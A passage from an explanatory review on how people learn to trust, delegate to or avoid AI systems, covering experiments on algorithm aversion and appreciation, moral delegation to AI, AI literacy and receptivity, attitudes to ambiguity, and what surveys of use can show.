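If she is confident in the machine, she performs a biopsy whenever it flags a patient. If she has little confidence in it, she follows her own judgment. If her confidence is moderate, she performs a biopsy either when both she and the machine flag the patient or when at least one of them does, depending on the details.

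An invented example shows how a doctor can get stuck. Suppose 10 in every 100 patients need a biopsy. The doctor is right about 80% of the patients who need one and 80% of those who don't. A better machine is right about 90% of each group, and a worse machine about 60%. The doctor's machine is in fact the better kind.

While she follows the machine, it flags 9 of the 10 patients who need a biopsy and 9 of the 90 who don't. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%), and each false alarm divides them by 4 (40% ÷ 10%). After nine of each, she is far more doubtful that it is the better kind. The machine also correctly cleared 81 healthy patients, which would have reassured her, but nobody biopsied them, so she never learns that it was right.

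Eventually she returns to using her own judgment. She biopsies 26 of every 100 patients, of whom 8 need it and 18 don't, and she can compare the machine's prediction with each result. The machine is right in about 23 of these cases and wrong in about 3, so her confidence in it recovers. When she resumes following the machine, the false alarms lower her confidence again.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the machine is better and cases that need action are rare enough (below about 28% with the numbers above). If the machine is worse and most cases need action (above about 70% with these numbers), the doctor may make the opposite error and settle permanently on the belief that the machine is better. Most of the machine's flags turn out to be correct because most patients need the procedure, and she never hears about the patients it missed.

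The model offers an explanation other than algorithm aversion for why professionals keep overruling good machines. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, wrote in a summary that people can override an algorithm without mistrusting it. The same failures also occur if the doctor does mistrust the machine and gives it somewhat too little weight.

The doctor remains in doubt indefinitely because she ignores some of the evidence. She draws the right conclusion from every biopsy but learns nothing from the patients she doesn't biopsy. In the example, a better machine should flag 18 patients in 100 and a worse one 42, so a doctor who knew these rates could tell which machine she had by counting its flags, without any extra biopsies. Few real supervisors know what rate to expect, however, so the model may still describe them well. A hospital could also help resolve the doubt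 by following up some of the patients who had no biopsy.

### How much people learn from use

Participants in Erlei's experiment had an easier task than the doctor, because they got feedback after every round. A randomly chosen system was right 67.5% of the time when three in ten systems were poor and 22.5% of the time when nine in ten were. Someone who delegated ten decisions and took five or more right answers as a sign of the better market would have identified the market correctly more than nine times in ten.

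But the people who had no scores learned little. Over the 30 rounds, they became more likely to delegate when three of the ten systems were poor and less likely when nine were. On the estimated trends, someone who started with a 50% chance of delegating would end at about 67% in the better market and 39% in the worse one. An average participant who wanted to maximise earnings should have ended near 100% and 0%. Their guesses about how many systems were poor hardly improved either, and were too high when three were poor and too low when six or nine were.

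One possible reason is that participants faced a milder form of the doctor's problem. When they answered for themselves, they found out whether they were right but learned nothing about the systems. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) avoided this problem in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by showing 240 people the AI's answer and the correct one after every round, whether or not they had delegated. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures.

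People still changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being right, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen four answers. One right answer should raise her estimate by (100 − 50) ÷ (4 + 1) = 10 points, to 60%. At the rate Biswas and colleagues found, it would rise to about 55%. They had measured how firmly people held their beliefs by asking what they would think after one right or wrong answer, so participants changed their beliefs less than their own predictions implied they should.

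They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 or 4 points higher. The researchers treat this as a failure to start afresh, and it was unhelpful in the experiment because success on one task was unrelated to success on another. With a real assistant, some carry-over is sensible, because a system that is error-prone in one task may well be error-prone in others. But a person who has checked a chatbot's grammar may then trust its medical advice without checking that too.

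Without feedback, people may learn nothing about how reliable an AI is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed science and logic questions with advisers, mostly AI chatbots. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbots 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. When they didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised people on whether someone in a picture was over or under 21. That experiment also gave no feedback and found no overall learning.

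Feedback also did not always stop people from accepting an unreliable chatbot's answers. In the first of Jones's experiments, students had four conversations with a chatbot that was wrong every time, and each time they learned that it was wrong. They then discussed with it a question they were unsure about, and 61% accepted its answer. These students rated the chatbot as unreliable, so they had noticed its record but accepted its answer because they found its argument persuasive.

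Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or ambiguous. A person who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result, and even then won't know how much the advice contributed. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes errors hard to spot.

Longer experience may still teach people where AI tends to fail. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI system that sometimes withheld its prediction and left the decision to them. This had a harmful influence on clinicians who were new to AI, but the researchers did not see the same effect in those who had used AI before. Knowing where AI tends to fail could explain the difference, but the researchers did not assign who had experience, so the two groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

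## The view that people tolerate uncertainty and sometimes use it

The explanation view and the quality view both assume that people want to be less uncertain. Communication scholars who studied illness found that patients sometimes don't. Someone who fears a fatal disease may put off a test because a bad result would end her hope. In 2001, Dale Brashers set out uncertainty management theory, which he based on such cases, and James Bradac compared it with uncertainty reduction theory.

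### Reasons to stay uncertain

According to the theory, people judge what their uncertainty means for them and then decide what to do about it. Babrow and Stone (2021), in *Theories of Communication and Uncertainty as a Foundation for Future Research*, explain that people who find uncertainty distressing may try to reduce it, while those who see it as an opportunity may keep or even increase it. Brashers and colleagues found both reactions among people with HIV. Ford, Babrow and Stohl (1996) found that women with breast cancer valued supportive messages that made a hopeless outlook seem less certain. Staying uncertain can take effort, because a person may have to avoid friends and relatives who would bring unwelcome news.

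More information can also leave people less certain but better off. A cancer patient who is nervous about a proposed treatment may look up the alternatives and end up unsure which to choose, but she now has a choice. Someone who believes everything a chatbot tells him about his symptoms might gain in the same way from asking a second chatbot and getting a different answer. Zhang and Xie note in their study of AI companions that uncertainty can also add excitement to personal relationships.

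A theory in which people may reduce, keep or increase their uncertainty can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so to test it, researchers have to find out how people feel about their uncertainty before seeing what they do. Walid Afifi and colleagues made the predictions more definite. In their version, people compare how uncertain they are with how uncertain they want to be, then consider what they would probably find if they looked for information and whether they could cope with it. Babrow and Stone report that tests have mostly supported this version, but the tests they list concern organ donation, sexual health and the care of elderly parents, not AI.

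### Handing a moral choice to an AI

The best evidence that people use uncertainty about AI comes from experimental economics. In surveys and hypothetical scenarios, people tend to say that machines should not make moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people still think so when they face such a decision themselves. Their two experiments had 5,639 participants.

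Each participant read about two real charities. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy a mosquito net for one child. The participant could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, which would buy vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the choices of about one participant in ten.

Participants could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and the others to another participant, whose own decision would count for both. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how well it chose.

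In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to another person. The 800 participants were mostly students in Karlsruhe. Half of them had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy instead of which donation to make, but this made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, which used samples designed to represent the German and American populations, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to another person.

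Hüholt and Szech tested whether people had avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. Some of another 592 Americans read that the stranger had already decided and would not have to do anything. The message hardly changed the share who delegated to a person (11.6% with it, 11% without), while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

It is well established that more people will pass this choice to an AI than to a stranger. Most people still chose for themselves, even when an AI was available. The stranger was a randomly drawn participant, so these results don't show that people would prefer an AI to someone who knows about charities.

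### Why the AI was more attractive

Hüholt and Szech think the AI gave people a better excuse to avoid a moral choice than a random stranger did. There are few good reasons to let a stranger make the choice, other than wanting to avoid it. But nobody can say how well an AI judges morally, so a person who wants to avoid the choice can persuade herself that the AI would choose better. Economists call this room for self-justification "moral wiggle room".

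The reasons people gave fit this account. In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 1 of the 27 who delegated to a person. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a more common reason among those who delegated to a person (12 of 27) than among those who delegated to the AI (13 of 68). The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so there was little reason to think it would make better decisions than those participants.

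The second experiment tested this account by making the choice hypothetical for about half of the participants. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more when the donation is real.

| Who could take over the choice | Delegated when the donation was real | Delegated when it was hypothetical | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | 29.7% | 25.9% | +3.8 |
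| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% | −4.7 |

More people delegated to the AI than to the stranger, and the gap was about 5 percentage points when the choice was hypothetical and 14 when it had real consequences. More than half of the difference came from people being less willing to trust a stranger with a real donation, which the researchers had not predicted. Hüholt and Szech also write that delegation to the AI was 40% less likely when the choice was hypothetical, but that figure compares two odds ratios. The share who delegated to the AI was only about 13% lower, falling from 29.7% with real consequences to 25.9% without them.

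After deciding, participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "AI can make good moral decisions", on a five-point scale. Those who could delegate to the AI averaged 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person averaged 2.47 in both cases. Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, being able to delegate to the AI must have raised the ratings, though not by much. Even the highest average was below the midpoint of 3.

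The data don't establish that people raised their ratings to excuse themselves. Participants might reasonably have rated the AI more highly because a university that lets an AI direct real money seems to vouch for it. One result counts somewhat against this explanation. With a real donation at stake, people who could delegate to the AI gave it higher ratings for feelings such as compassion and guilt, but not for thinking and planning. An apparent endorsement from a university should have raised the ratings for thinking and planning at least as much.

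People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible than those who chose for themselves. The difference was about 0.8 points on a five-point scale for those who delegated to a person and about 1.0 for those who delegated to the AI. Delegating may have made people feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

The largest gap in the evidence is that all participants knew equally little about the AI, so the experiments can't show that people delegated because its moral ability was unknown. Hüholt and Szech expect that information about the AI would make people delegate more, which would be odd if they were taking advantage of not knowing. A direct test would tell some participants that the AI merely imitates people like them. If those participants delegated less than the others, the wiggle-room account would look much stronger.

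### Do people who know less about AI like it more?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite, which is also what should happen if explanations build trust. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

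Their first study compared 27 countries and found that people were less positive about AI in countries with more AI talent. The talent index counts things like AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it may describe a country's technology industry better than it describes what the public knows. The other six studies gave people a 17- or 25-question multiple-choice quiz about AI. This table shows the results of five of them, with the last column calculated from the published test statistics.

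| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer | Variation that quiz scores account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
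| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |

In the remaining study, people with lower scores were more receptive to AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people with higher scores were more receptive to it for tasks like checking facts.

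Tully and colleagues attribute this pattern to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a machine can write a love poem without having been in love may find it magical and be attracted to it for that reason. People with lower quiz scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the sample of 1,006 Americans, this sense of magic statistically accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between scores and receptivity.

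An American Marketing Association summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), warns that emphasizing AI's magic may lead consumers to overestimate it. Yet among the 1,000 online participants, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more receptive to it even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the study of past AI use and reproduced the overall link, but found that it came mostly from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. He estimated that the probability of never having used a given tool of these kinds rose from 50% among people with very low scores to 82% among those with very high scores. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, which could easily be due to chance. The link for writing assistants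 became clearer when he used the original study's statistical controls, so he does not conclude that it is zero.

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. A participant who clicked at random would do badly on the quiz and would also appear to have used several tools that most people had never tried. The effect would be weaker for writing assistants, which about two thirds of participants had used. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the link remained after Tully and colleagues adjusted for scores on a general-knowledge quiz, which a careless participant would also fail.

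Studies disagree about whether people who know more about AI are more accepting of it. *Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* describes how people who know little about AI become uncertain, distrust it and resist it. *Psychological and Contextual Factors of AI Acceptance Among Informal Caregivers* cites findings that AI literacy and self-rated knowledge are associated with greater acceptance. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) reports that people who understood AI ethics better found AI less acceptable, while frequent users of generative AI found it more acceptable. Some of this disagreement probably comes from how studies measure knowledge, since people who use AI a lot may rate their own knowledge highly without being able to pass a quiz.

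Tully and colleagues did not teach anybody about AI, so they can't show that learning about it makes people less receptive. Xu and colleagues did explain a chatbot to people, who then liked it slightly more. Tully and colleagues also did not measure uncertainty, and people who know little about AI may feel surer about it than experts do. Their results therefore count against the idea that knowledge makes people keener on AI, but only weakly support the idea that uncertainty attracts people to it.

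### Accepting a black box

In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (2025), Ryan, Hogg and colleagues interviewed 21 users of health apps such as Headspace and Flo, and asked them about not knowing how a system works. Several said they didn't need to know how an AI reached its recommendation, as long as it seemed reasonable. One explained, "If the conclusion isn't outrageous and I think it's useful, I'll do it." Others pointed out that people often can't explain their own hunches either.

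They tolerated not knowing how an app reached its answers (functional uncertainty) more easily than not knowing about the company behind it (structural uncertainty). Several wanted to know what personal data an app used, and many wanted to know whether the company would sell it. Some were also warier of AI advice about mental health than about physical health, because they thought moods were harder to measure than steps or heart rate.

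They also wanted some evidence of quality. Several would trust an app more if doctors recommended it, and one mentioned approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Another accepted the black box if the developers had trained it on a large and diverse sample. These users could do without an explanation partly because they hoped someone competent had checked the app.

The participants, aged 20 to 36, had answered an advertisement on a Stanford psychiatry department website. The interviews took place in August and September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and relied partly on videos of imagined workplace health tools. The interviews show that some people find this attitude natural, but they don't show how common it is or whether these users would follow bad advice.

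### Misjudged doubts and other people's losses

A defender of the quality view would say that people who tolerate uncertainty may do so only because they underestimate the risk. Users who know little about a subject cannot reliably judge an answer by whether it seems reasonable. The students in Jones's experiment accepted a persuasive answer from a chatbot that had been wrong every time before. In Erlei's experiment, when most of the systems were poor, people who saw no accuracy scores underestimated the number of poor ones.

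A defender of the explanation view could add that an answer may seem reasonable until the user learns where it came from, as with the medical chatbot trained on forum posts.

Uncertainty about AI also differs from much of the uncertainty in illness. Often no doctor can predict how a patient's disease will progress, whereas an AI developer may know how often its product fails and choose not to say. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies selling to people who know little about AI might promote "an aura of magic", though they add that companies should not exploit these customers. A company that promoted this aura while withholding poor test results would be the one benefiting from its customers' uncertainty.

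Choosing to remain uncertain may also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Participants who delegated the donation lost nothing if the AI chose badly, but children at risk of malaria or vitamin A deficiency might have. Similarly, someone who avoids an HIV test may infect a partner. Participants who delegated also gave up the chance to learn what the AI had chosen, so they could not have judged it better next time.

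Supporters of the tolerance view can accept all this and still argue that nobody has time to investigate every tool. Their advice is most convincing when the user can check the output, can undo a mistake and would suffer most of the harm from it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe meets these conditions fairly well. The nurse who had ChatGPT draft his patients' charts meets them less well, because he could correct any error he noticed, but much of the harm from one he missed would fall on the patient.

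## Whether uncertainty keeps people from relying on AI

The explanation view and the quality view share the premise that people use a system less when they are unsure about it. The donation experiments already fit this premise badly, since more people handed the choice to an AI they knew nothing about than to a stranger.

Expecting a system to do badly is different from not knowing how well it will do. Someone who has found that a weather app is wrong every other day has a low opinion of the app but little uncertainty about how accurate it is. Much of the research on why people refuse good algorithms concerns low opinions of the algorithms, though people often cite it as evidence about uncertainty.

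### Losing confidence after an error

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts. Later reviews found the same, but people often still preferred human experts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this preference and tested one possible cause.

In the largest of their five experiments, 1,036 online participants predicted a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. They could base their bonus on their own forecast or on a statistical model's. A perfect forecast earned a dollar, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. Before choosing, some participants went through ten practice forecasts and saw how well they, the model, or both had done. This table is based on numbers from *Reproducing the original findings*, a set of course notes that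 reanalyses the data.

| Results people had seen before choosing | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

The model's forecasts were off by about four ranks on average and the participants' by about eight, so everyone should have chosen the model. Participants who had seen both sets of results had the best evidence for this but chose the model least often.

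These people should also have been the least uncertain about the model, because they had watched it make ten forecasts, while the people in the top row had only a description of it. So people used the model less when they had more evidence about its quality, which is the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty kept them from relying on it.

Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in its forecasts from about 3.7 to 3.35 on a five-point scale. Their average confidence in their own forecasts was even lower, at about 2.9. Across the experiments, people tended to bet on the forecaster they had more confidence in. But most of those who were equally confident in both chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results, so lost confidence in the model can't fully explain why people chose the human.

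In three of the other experiments, a model and the participants predicted how well business students had done. The model came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, and participants about 14%. Anyone who had expected a "sophisticated" model to be very accurate had good reason to think less of it after seeing that record, but it was a mistake to prefer a forecaster who did even worse.

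The effect may also be temporary. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people plan flood defences over ten rounds. An adviser, labelled either an algorithm or an expert, gave one very bad forecast and then nine good ones. The researchers didn't find that the bad forecast put people off the algorithm more than the expert, and use of the algorithm's advice then grew faster than use of the expert's. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, who made a single choice, these people could see the adviser's forecasts improve. But with only 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in use of the algorithm's advice.

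### Following an algorithm nobody has explained

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them the figure of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some read that the figure was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average. The weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

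Participants followed the algorithm's advice more, even though they learned almost nothing about how it worked or how accurate it was. They were right to follow it, because its estimate was close to the man's actual weight of 164 pounds.

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, in which people guessed how attractive somebody would find a potential date. The researchers expected participants to shift their guesses 14 percentage points less towards an algorithm's advice than towards other people's, but participants shifted them about 11 points more.

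The two sets of findings are compatible, because people seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and some lose it when they see errors. Logg and colleagues also reused Dietvorst's airline task without showing anyone the model's results, and 66% of participants chose the model over their own forecast. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model. In Dietvorst's experiment, too, most people who hadn't seen the model's results bet on it.

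Whether people appreciate algorithms also depends on how appreciation is measured. In another of Logg's experiments, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the person's guess and almost all the way towards the algorithm's. They actually moved 24% of the way towards the person's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they relied more on the algorithm but also fell further short of the ideal reliance on it.

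People can also rely on a system too much when they don't know how good it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, but only when the researchers hid how poor it was. These participants had expected too much of AI. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) also found evidence of both underuse and overuse.

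Doubt about an answer can lead people to rely on AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who were unsure of an answer declined to give one far less often when they could get AI advice, even though they were still allowed to decline and the advice could be wrong.

### When the outcome itself is hard to predict

Some uncertainty comes from the task itself, so improving the system can't remove it. Next quarter's sales, for example, depend on events that haven't happened yet, so even the best possible forecast will usually be off. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people were less willing to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were less predictable (*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, 2020).

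In the main experiments, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best strategy. The tasks had different amounts of built-in randomness. As the randomness increased, more participants chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

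Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to what they call diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by ten and by twelve. People with this attitude will gamble on a forecaster who might be exactly right.

Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The algorithm has the lower average error, 4 against 5. But if someone's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size, their average displeasure is √4 = 2 with the algorithm and ½ × 0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.6 with the person, so they will prefer the person. In a predictable task, a good algorithm is nearly always exact, so the person has little chance of doing better.

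This attitude also appears when people choose between two models, so it isn't specifically a dislike of machines. When both models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it also made larger errors. But people who reject an algorithm may be wrong to think they are more likely than it is to be perfect, because randomness lowers everyone's chance of a perfect forecast, including their own.

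These studies show that uncertainty can reduce the use of AI, but the uncertainty is about the outcome being predicted, not about how the algorithm works. Explaining the algorithm more fully would not make next quarter's sales easier to predict. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that persuading people to use algorithms where outcomes are hard to predict is "not a case of waiting until technology improves".

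### Measuring attitudes to unknown odds

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* reports a more direct test, a laboratory experiment that measured how people felt about not knowing a forecaster's accuracy and whether this affected their trust. Participants dealt with financial forecasts from either a human analyst or a machine-learning system, with real payments at stake.

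A person who avoids an AI system may dislike unknown odds or may think the system is bad. To separate these explanations, economists ask a participant to choose between winning a prize if some event happens and winning the same prize with a stated probability. They adjust the probability until the participant has no preference between the two. That final probability is her matching probability for the event.

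Suppose a forecast's error can be small, medium or large. The researcher finds the participant's matching probability for each of these three events and for each pair, such as "small or medium". Whatever the participant believes, her probabilities for the three single events must add up to 1, so they average ⅓, and her probabilities for the three pairs average ⅔. If her matching probabilities have different averages, the cause must be her attitude to ambiguity, not her opinion of the forecaster.

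A standard pair of indices captures two such departures. If *s* is her average matching probability for single events and *c* is her average for pairs, then:

ambiguity aversion = 1 − *c* − *s*

insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (*c* − *s*)

Both scores are zero for someone who treats unknown odds like known ones. The aversion score is positive if she dislikes unknown odds and negative if she prefers them. The insensitivity score measures how poorly she distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, and it reaches 1 if she treats them all alike. For example, a participant with *s* = 0.40 and *c* = 0.65 has an aversion score of −0.05 and an insensitivity score of 0.25. She slightly prefers unknown odds and reacts to changes in likelihood only three quarters as strongly as she should.

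In the financial experiment, participants were ambiguity-seeking on average, and their ambiguity seeking and insensitivity were about the same for the human and the machine. But they expected the machine to be more accurate, and this optimism predicted greater trust in it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that people avoid AI because they particularly dislike its unknown odds.

*Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* (2024) offers a likely reason why people can like ambiguity even though many avoid the urn with the unknown mix of balls. People usually dislike complete ambiguity, such as that urn presents, but many like a small amount of it. An investor faces less than complete ambiguity, having at least some idea of how often analysts are right.

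Beliefs about accuracy also had less influence on trust among the more insensitive participants. Suppose an investor thinks the machine is right 80% of the time and the human 60%. If her insensitivity halves the distance of each figure from 50%, she will act as though they were 65% and 55%, and her preference for the machine will be weaker. She would likewise treat a machine that is right 20% of the time as though it were right 35% of the time. Insensitivity could thus lead people to underuse good systems and overuse bad ones. Similarly, Erlei and colleagues found that participants delegated less as poor systems became more common, but did not adjust nearly enough.

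People who knew more about finance were more insensitive. The researchers think these participants may have perceived more ambiguity in the forecasts, perhaps because they knew how much can go wrong. But the researchers did not assign insensitivity or financial knowledge at random, so other differences between participants could explain these links.

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, also found that people had similar attitudes to ambiguity whether they faced a person or a machine. Participants played a trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who may return a share or keep it all. The other player was either a person or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as people did. Participants' attitudes to ambiguity affected how much they trusted the other player. They still trusted the machine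 more and looked angrier when they faced a person, apparently because being cheated by a person hurts more than losing to a machine.

None of these experiments varied how precisely people knew an AI's accuracy. Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, has registered a trial that will. Nguyen plans to have 300 people in Vietnam estimate the calories in photographed meals, see an AI's estimate, and revise their own. Before revising, 125 will read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, 125 will read that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and 50 will read nothing about its accuracy. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026, and Nguyen has not reported results.

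The midpoint of the range is 80, so someone who cares only about average accuracy should respond equally to both statements. Nguyen's prediction comes from a model in which people weigh the worst case against the best:

perceived accuracy = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

Someone who puts 70% of the weight on the worst case will treat the range as 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 95 = 74, while someone who puts 30% on it will treat the range as 86. The range should therefore reduce reliance among people who dislike ambiguity and increase it among those who like it. These effects could cancel out in the average, so the trial also measures each person's attitude to ambiguity with bets on two real urns. Nguyen says the sample is large enough to detect the predicted pattern but not to rule it out.

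### Distaste, low expectations or the wish to decide

If people don't particularly dislike AI's unknown odds, they might refuse it for some other reason. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, sets out two possibilities in a mathematical model of someone judging a piece of work. The judge may believe that humans are better on average, or may dislike work by algorithms whatever its quality. In the model, the advantage of a human over an algorithm is:

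*w* × (expected human ability − expected algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

The weight *w* is large when the judge can't tell much from the work and so relies on prior beliefs. Suppose the judge thinks humans are 10 points better. If her prior beliefs and the work are equally informative, *w* is ½ and humans have a 5-point advantage. If the work is nine times as informative, *w* is 1/10 and the advantage shrinks to 1 point. Dislike doesn't shrink this way, so a bias that remains despite clear evidence of quality must come from dislike.

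To test the model, Antoniou had 349 people in the UK judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and paid them 50 pence for each correct judgment. Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from economists, told others that the same answers came from AI chatbots, and told the rest nothing about the source. Half the participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and half got questions that called for judgment, where prior beliefs should matter more. Antoniou found no sign that people favoured the economists on either kind of question.

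This is evidence against a large bias, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. For the mathematical questions, the study counted humans and AI as equivalent if the shares of their answers that people accepted differed by less than 15 percentage points. The model is based on the assumption that ability varies as much among humans as among algorithms. It therefore leaves out the people the premise is about, who think that chatbots are as good as economists on average but are much less sure about any given chatbot.

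People may also refuse AI because they want to decide for themselves. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate both to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, and they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. The results for the AI alone would have looked like algorithm aversion.

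A wish for control would also explain why participants in Erlei's experiment still made many decisions themselves when they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. It also fits Logg's airline results, where more people rejected the model when the alternative was their own forecast. But overconfidence could produce the same pattern. Logg's participants were more confident in their own forecasts than in another participant's, and people who hear that an agent outperforms them may privately doubt it.

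In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp tested whether people value making a choice apart from any benefit it brings. A majority of participants did, while a substantial minority preferred not to choose. The minority is relevant here too, because people who want to avoid a moral choice may persuade themselves that an AI is good at making it, as Hüholt and Szech suggested.

If people want control, a little may be enough. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. Being able to make even slight adjustments made them more satisfied and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were, although they had learned nothing new about how it worked.

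Seeing a model's errors puts people off using it, even when they wouldn't be making the forecasts themselves. In one of Dietvorst's original experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so they gave up control either way. Those who had seen the model's results were still less likely to choose it. The wish for control therefore can't fully explain why people avoid models, though it may add to the effect of seeing errors.

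### What surveys of use and trust can show

Surveys can reach far more people than these experiments and ask about the tools they really use, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults who had used AI considered everyday tasks that an AI agent might take over. Those who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, as did those who had already used AI for the task and those who expected to save money. Trust may have made people more willing to delegate, or good experiences may have raised both their trust and their willingness. Many also wrote that they would let AI do much of the work if they kept some oversight or the final say, so their answers can't simply be divided into using AI and refusing it.

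When national surveys show that use of AI has grown but trust has not, doubt may still be holding people back. The invented figures below describe a country of 100 adults in two successive years.

| | Trust AI | Of these, use it | Don't trust AI | Of these, use it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 |
| Year 2 | 45 | 36 (80%) | 55 | 24 (44%) | 60 |

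Use of AI rises by half while trust in it falls. Yet in both years, people who trust AI are much more likely to use it, and distrust may still be stopping some of the others from using it. Use could have risen both among people who trust AI and among those who don't for some other reason, such as a lower price, an employer's instructions, or a phone maker building a chatbot into its products.

The rise in use could also have caused the fall in trust. If new users start with high expectations and then see mistakes, as Dietvorst's participants did, many may trust AI less but keep using it because it saves time.

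Such figures can still show that some people use AI without trusting it, as 24 of the 60 users do in the second year. But we can't tell from them how many of the 31 people who neither trust nor use it would start using it if they no longer had doubts. Some may have no need for it. Others may object to its effects on jobs or schools, and would still object even if they understood the system perfectly.

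The wording of survey questions also makes it hard to tell whether distrust keeps people from using AI. A person who tells a pollster that she doesn't trust "AI" may be thinking of faked videos and still rely on the translation app on her phone. If researchers ask about a particular tool and survey the same people again a year later, they can at least establish whether the distrust came before or after people stopped using it.

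## Whether explanations inform users or only reassure them

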